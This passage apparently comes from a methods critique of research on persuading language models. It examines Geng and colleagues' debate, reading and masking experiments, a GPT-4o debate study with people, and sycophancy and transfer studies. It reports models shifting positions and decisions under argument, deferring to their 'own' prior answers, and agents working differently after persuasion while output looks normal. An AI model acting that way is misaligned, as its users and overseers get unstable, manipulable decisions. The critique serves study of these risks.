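*Each cell gives the percentage of stated positions that changed / the percentage of decisions that changed.*

Some of these averages don't match the appendix. For example, Grok's decisions changed after reading in 23.3 per cent of cases in the main table, but in an average of 32.5 per cent across the 14 texts in the appendix. Geng also wrote for AIhub that Grok was "trained" on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy, but the text was only in its context window.

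### Which changes exceed noise

In the same article, Geng writes that statistical tests show the shifts are "not noise". The tests in the paper's appendix compare the proportion of changed answers with zero. That proportion cannot be negative, so a model that answered at random would easily produce a significant result. The tests should have used the null flip rate as the baseline, but the study did not measure it. The paper also doesn't give the sampling temperature, which would help in estimating that rate.

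Two independent answers from an unchanged model differ at most half the time. Random variation alone therefore can't explain GPT-5's 72.7 per cent, but 54.7 per cent is too close to that limit to be conclusive with only 60 questions. Even the higher figure may be inflated, because the researchers chose questions on which the two models had disagreed. If they also used the answers from that selection as the "before" measurement, regression to the mean would have added to the changes.

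The changes in decisions are much weaker evidence. After a debate, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 17.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b to 40.6 per cent for GPT-5. Random variation alone could produce similar rates without any debate, if gpt-oss-120b made its usual decision 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so 72 per cent of the time. Gemini changed between 23 and 33 per cent of its decisions after each of the 14 texts, whatever the author's politics, which suggests that much of the change came from the tasks.

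Noise could also explain some of the gaps between opinions and decisions. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7 per cent of its stated positions and 9.9 per cent of its decisions. Geng and colleagues interpret such differences as a partial misalignment between belief and behaviour, but decisions may also flip more often than stated positions in the null condition.

The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and these ratings are the best evidence of a real effect. The scoring has the regression-to-the-mean problem described earlier, because a change counts as positive when it goes against the model's first answer. But even a model that picked 0 or 100 by tossing a coin would change by only 50 points on average. Grok averaged 54 to 56 points after three of the conservative texts, so noise alone cannot explain its changes. Normally distributed noise would need a standard deviation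 of about 37 points to produce GPT-5's 29-point change after a debate, and noise that large is unlikely.

After reading the progressive texts, Grok changed 14 to 28 per cent of its stated positions, but its average rating score barely moved (−0.2 points). Some of the changed positions may be noise. The scoring may also have hidden a real shift, because a model that is already progressive and becomes more so gets a negative score.

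The flip rates after progressive texts offer a rough substitute for the missing baseline. The average rates after conservative and progressive texts were, respectively, 34 and 20 per cent for Grok, 27 and 9 for Claude, 15 and 6 for GPT-5, and 15 and 11 for Gemini. If the progressive texts had no real effect, subtracting their rates leaves effects of about 14, 18, 10 and 5 percentage points for the conservative texts, in the same order. The true effects may be larger, since progressive texts can also change answers. Geng and colleagues point out that the models started mostly progressive, which left more room to move towards conservative answers.

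### Technique, length and the missing placebo

The choice of persuasion technique had no significant effect on decisions (p = 0.98). GPT-5 changed between 40.0 and 43.9 per cent of its decisions, depending on the technique, and Claude changed between 36.7 and 43.9 per cent. Any argument may have been enough to change a decision, the models may have been responding merely to being argued with, or most of the changes may have been noise. A placebo conversation would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none.

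Technique had a significant effect on stated positions, but the ranking of techniques depends on the measure. With GPT-5, information changed the most positions (72.7 per cent) and appeals to values the fewest (60.8 per cent), yet appeals to values moved the ratings furthest, by 35.6 points compared with 29.4. The published effect sizes and p-values imply that the analysis treated the three runs as its only subjects, so a significant result doesn't show that the difference would hold for other questions.

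The results by conversation length are better evidence that the conversations affected decisions. Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude, using the information and empathy techniques. Stated positions changed early, while decisions changed more as the number of rounds grew. There is no reason to expect a null flip rate to rise with the number of rounds. The increase could still come from adding turns of any kind, although Temkit's AMEL study found that turns beyond the first five had almost no effect.

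The reading test compared readings of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer readings from conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts changed answers early or not at all. But the researchers used only four texts, chosen because they had produced observable changes. If a text was chosen partly because its full-length shift was large by chance, the measured shift will tend to increase towards that length.

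The study does have something close to a mirror condition, since it includes texts from both political sides, and Geng and colleagues report that stated positions moved towards the politics of the text. This is evidence against an effect of length or reading alone, but weaker evidence that the model adopted a stance, because it had just written a summary meant to capture the author's spirit and may still have been speaking for the author. The texts that moved Grok most included *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, which each changed 51 per cent of its positions, compared with 16 per cent for *The Prince*. A modern conservative text gives a persuaded reader more reasons to change position on today's policies, but it also makes the author's answers easier to guess.

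### The masking test

To find out what drove the shifts, Geng and colleagues used embeddings to pick the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest to each policy question. They either replaced those sentences with a marker or gave the model only those sentences. The test covered two models, six texts and ten questions.

| Sentences selected | Grok 4, conservative | Grok 4, progressive | DeepSeek V3.1, conservative | DeepSeek V3.1, progressive |
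|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 90.0 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 86.7 / 76.7 | 73.3 / 63.3 | 16.6 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| 50 | 83.3 / 90.0 | 76.7 / 70.0 | 10.0 / 13.3 | 20.0 / 6.7 |
| 100 | 90.0 / 86.7 | 83.3 / 73.3 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 3.3 |
| 200 | 90.0 / 90.0 | 53.4 / 73.3 | 6.7 / 13.3 | 27.8 / 6.7 |

*Percentage of positions changed when the selected sentences were removed / kept alone.*

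The researchers conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broad framing of the whole text, partly because the selected sentences alone "fail" to produce the same degree of change. Grok's results contradict this. When given 50 or more of the sentences alone, it changed 87 to 90 per cent of its positions for conservative material, compared with 90 per cent after the full texts. For progressive material, it changed 70 to 73 per cent with the sentences alone and 70 per cent after the full texts.

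For Grok, then, the relevant sentences were sufficient but mostly not necessary, as one would expect if the text made the same case many times. Sentences can have an effect even if masking them changes little, because other sentences make the same case. At 25 words a sentence, 200 sentences make up only about 6 per cent of an 80,000-word text, so the masked version still contained most of the argument.

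The most useful controls to add would be 200 sentences chosen at random from the same text and another 200 from a cookbook. If the random political sentences shifted the model's positions as much as the relevant ones did, the text's general outlook would be a plausible cause. If the cookbook sentences also shifted them, the original positions were probably unstable.

Grok's answers to these ten questions may have been unstable. In the main results, no conservative text changed more than 51 per cent of Grok's positions and no progressive text more than 27.5 per cent, so the rates of 90 and 70 per cent suggest that these questions were unusual. If the researchers picked questions on which Grok had already changed its answer, and kept the same first answers for comparison, any later text might appear to change Grok's answers again.

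The samples are also small. With three texts on each side and ten questions, a percentage normally represents 30 answers, so a single answer changes it by 3.3 points. Removing 200 sentences cut Grok's rate for progressive texts by about 17 points but raised DeepSeek's by about 18. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error for Grok's fall would be about 24 points.

### What the decision tasks measure

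The decision tasks concern the subject the models have just discussed or read about. In one example from the appendix, the models debate whether a city should allow a street performance that lacks some of its permits, and a model then decides the same case as a city official. The tasks therefore test whether stated positions and decisions agree, but not whether the effect transfers to an unrelated task.

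The examples also suggest that only some of the tasks involved tools. The street performance example requires a written decision, while the tool example comes from the policy questions used for reading and web research. The shifts of 17.8 to 40.6 per cent after debates were therefore probably changes in written decisions.

In the tool example, a border officer has to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. The grader counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although an officer who favoured more immigration might also deny entry to someone without papers. In the street performance example, the official can allow the performance, scale it down or halt it, but the grader must label every reply as for or against. A compromise could receive different labels before and after the debate even if the model proposed the same thing both times.

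The grading was partly blind. The grader, GPT-5-mini, received the question and the reply without the earlier conversation, so it was not told which replies came after a debate. The paper doesn't report a test of whether phrases in the replies gave this away, or a comparison with human graders. GPT-5-mini also belongs to the same family as one of the models it graded.

### A debate between people and GPT-4o

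Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and measured opinion change on both sides of a debate. In the debates, GPT-4o argued against the participant's opinion on one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Some participants debated a standard chatbot, others debated one that had been given their background and opinions, and a control group only read a fixed statement of the opposing view.

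| Condition | Average change in people | Average change in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

*Absolute change on a five-point scale.*

As with the flip rate, random variation alone produces some absolute change. People in the control group, who read a statement, changed on average about 86 per cent as much as those who debated the standard chatbot, and the difference was not significant. Without the control group, the debaters' average change of 0.87 would have looked like a substantial effect of debating.

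GPT-4o has no such baseline. The researchers instructed it to take a side, treated that side as its initial opinion and asked for its rating only after the debate. Its change in the control group is zero by construction. If GPT-4o would have given a more moderate rating straight after its opening statement, part of the 1.19 points did not come from the participant. The researchers could have measured this by asking for a rating at that point in a separate branch.

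Jiang and colleagues also conclude that personalisation amplified the model's shift, but the difference of 0.29 points has a p-value of about 0.10, calculated from the published standard deviations. The personalised prompt also included the participant's written argument, so it gave the model more of the opposing case. The kind of appeal made little difference, as did the choice of technique in Geng's study. GPT-4o changed its stance after about 41 per cent of messages with a logical argument, 40 per cent with an emotional appeal and 40 per cent with a personal story.

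### Resistance to distant positions

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) avoids much of the noise problem by measuring probabilities. Eight models judged 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly for seven of the models and took 20 samples for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then reminded the model of its earlier answer and gave it an argument for a position one to six steps away. Some control runs contained only the reminder, and others contained an argument for the model's own side, but the main regressions cover only the opposing arguments.

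Most models moved a larger share of the way towards nearby positions than towards distant ones. GPT-5.4 covered 47 per cent of the gap when the proposed position was up to two steps away, but 13 per cent when it was four or more. The difference in absolute movement is smaller, since 47 per cent of two steps is 0.9 steps and 13 per cent of five steps is 0.65. Arguments for distant positions still moved the model, but rarely all the way to the proposed position. Weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain the smaller share. A grader who did not know the distances rated all 546 arguments, and adjusting for those ratings, length and sentiment changed the estimated effect of distance by at most 19 per cent.

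This result helps in interpreting GPT-5's 72.7 per cent. The model's ratings in that condition moved by 29 points out of 100, or about 1.8 steps on a seven-point scale. A shift that modest can cross the midpoint and count as a complete reversal when the model has to choose a side.

A second experiment suggests how a model's own concessions might contribute to a debate's effect. The researchers gave each model a position it had not preferred, without any argument, and attributed it to different sources. GPT-4o came to favour that position over its original answer in 91 per cent of trials when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44 per cent when it was the user's and 17 per cent when it was another AI's. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13, 11 and 8 per cent. Consistency with earlier messages could therefore explain a large part of a debate's effect in some older models. The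 study did not test GPT-5, so it does not show how much consistency contributed to Geng's largest figures.

In a third experiment, a model gave an opinion, heard from three copies of itself and answered again. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 when all three copies agreed with it, and by 0.27 when two of the three disagreed. Confidence can evidently rise during a discussion even when most of the arguments oppose the model's first answer, which is another reason to include a placebo conversation. None of the experiments tests transfer, because the model always answers the same dilemma again.

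### Tests on other tasks

Huang, Kwak and An (2026) ran a related test, not a replication of Geng's study, in which they tried several persuasion strategies on six models over multiple turns. The questions covered facts, medicine and social bias, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed extreme compliance. This study, too, measured the beliefs that models stated under persuasive pressure.

*Belief Engine* (2026) notes that a debate transcript often doesn't show whether an agent's stance moved because of evidence, anchoring, drift from its role, echoing or a changed prompt. The paper's software stores each argument and updates a numerical stance by a fixed rule. One setting controls how much weight evidence receives, and another controls how strongly the agent holds to its starting point. This makes each change traceable in agents that use the software, but it cannot explain the changes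 in Geng's models, which had no such record.

Jeong and colleagues come closest to testing transfer. After checking an agent's stance, they either tried to persuade it on a matter irrelevant to its next task or held a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. The agent then wrote code or did web research, for instance on ways to help a friend quit an addictive habit. They report that persuasion can change how the agent carries out such tasks even when the final output looks normal.

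The tasks are much further from the induction than Geng's, and the neutral conversation controls for the number of turns, but not for being argued with. A bigger problem is that an irrelevant opinion gives the model no reason to write code differently, so by the criteria used here, even a reliable change on such a task is evidence of leakage. A test of stance transfer would need a position that implies a specific change in behavior. For example, an agent persuaded that thoroughness matters more than speed should consult more sources, and one persuaded of the opposite should consult fewer.
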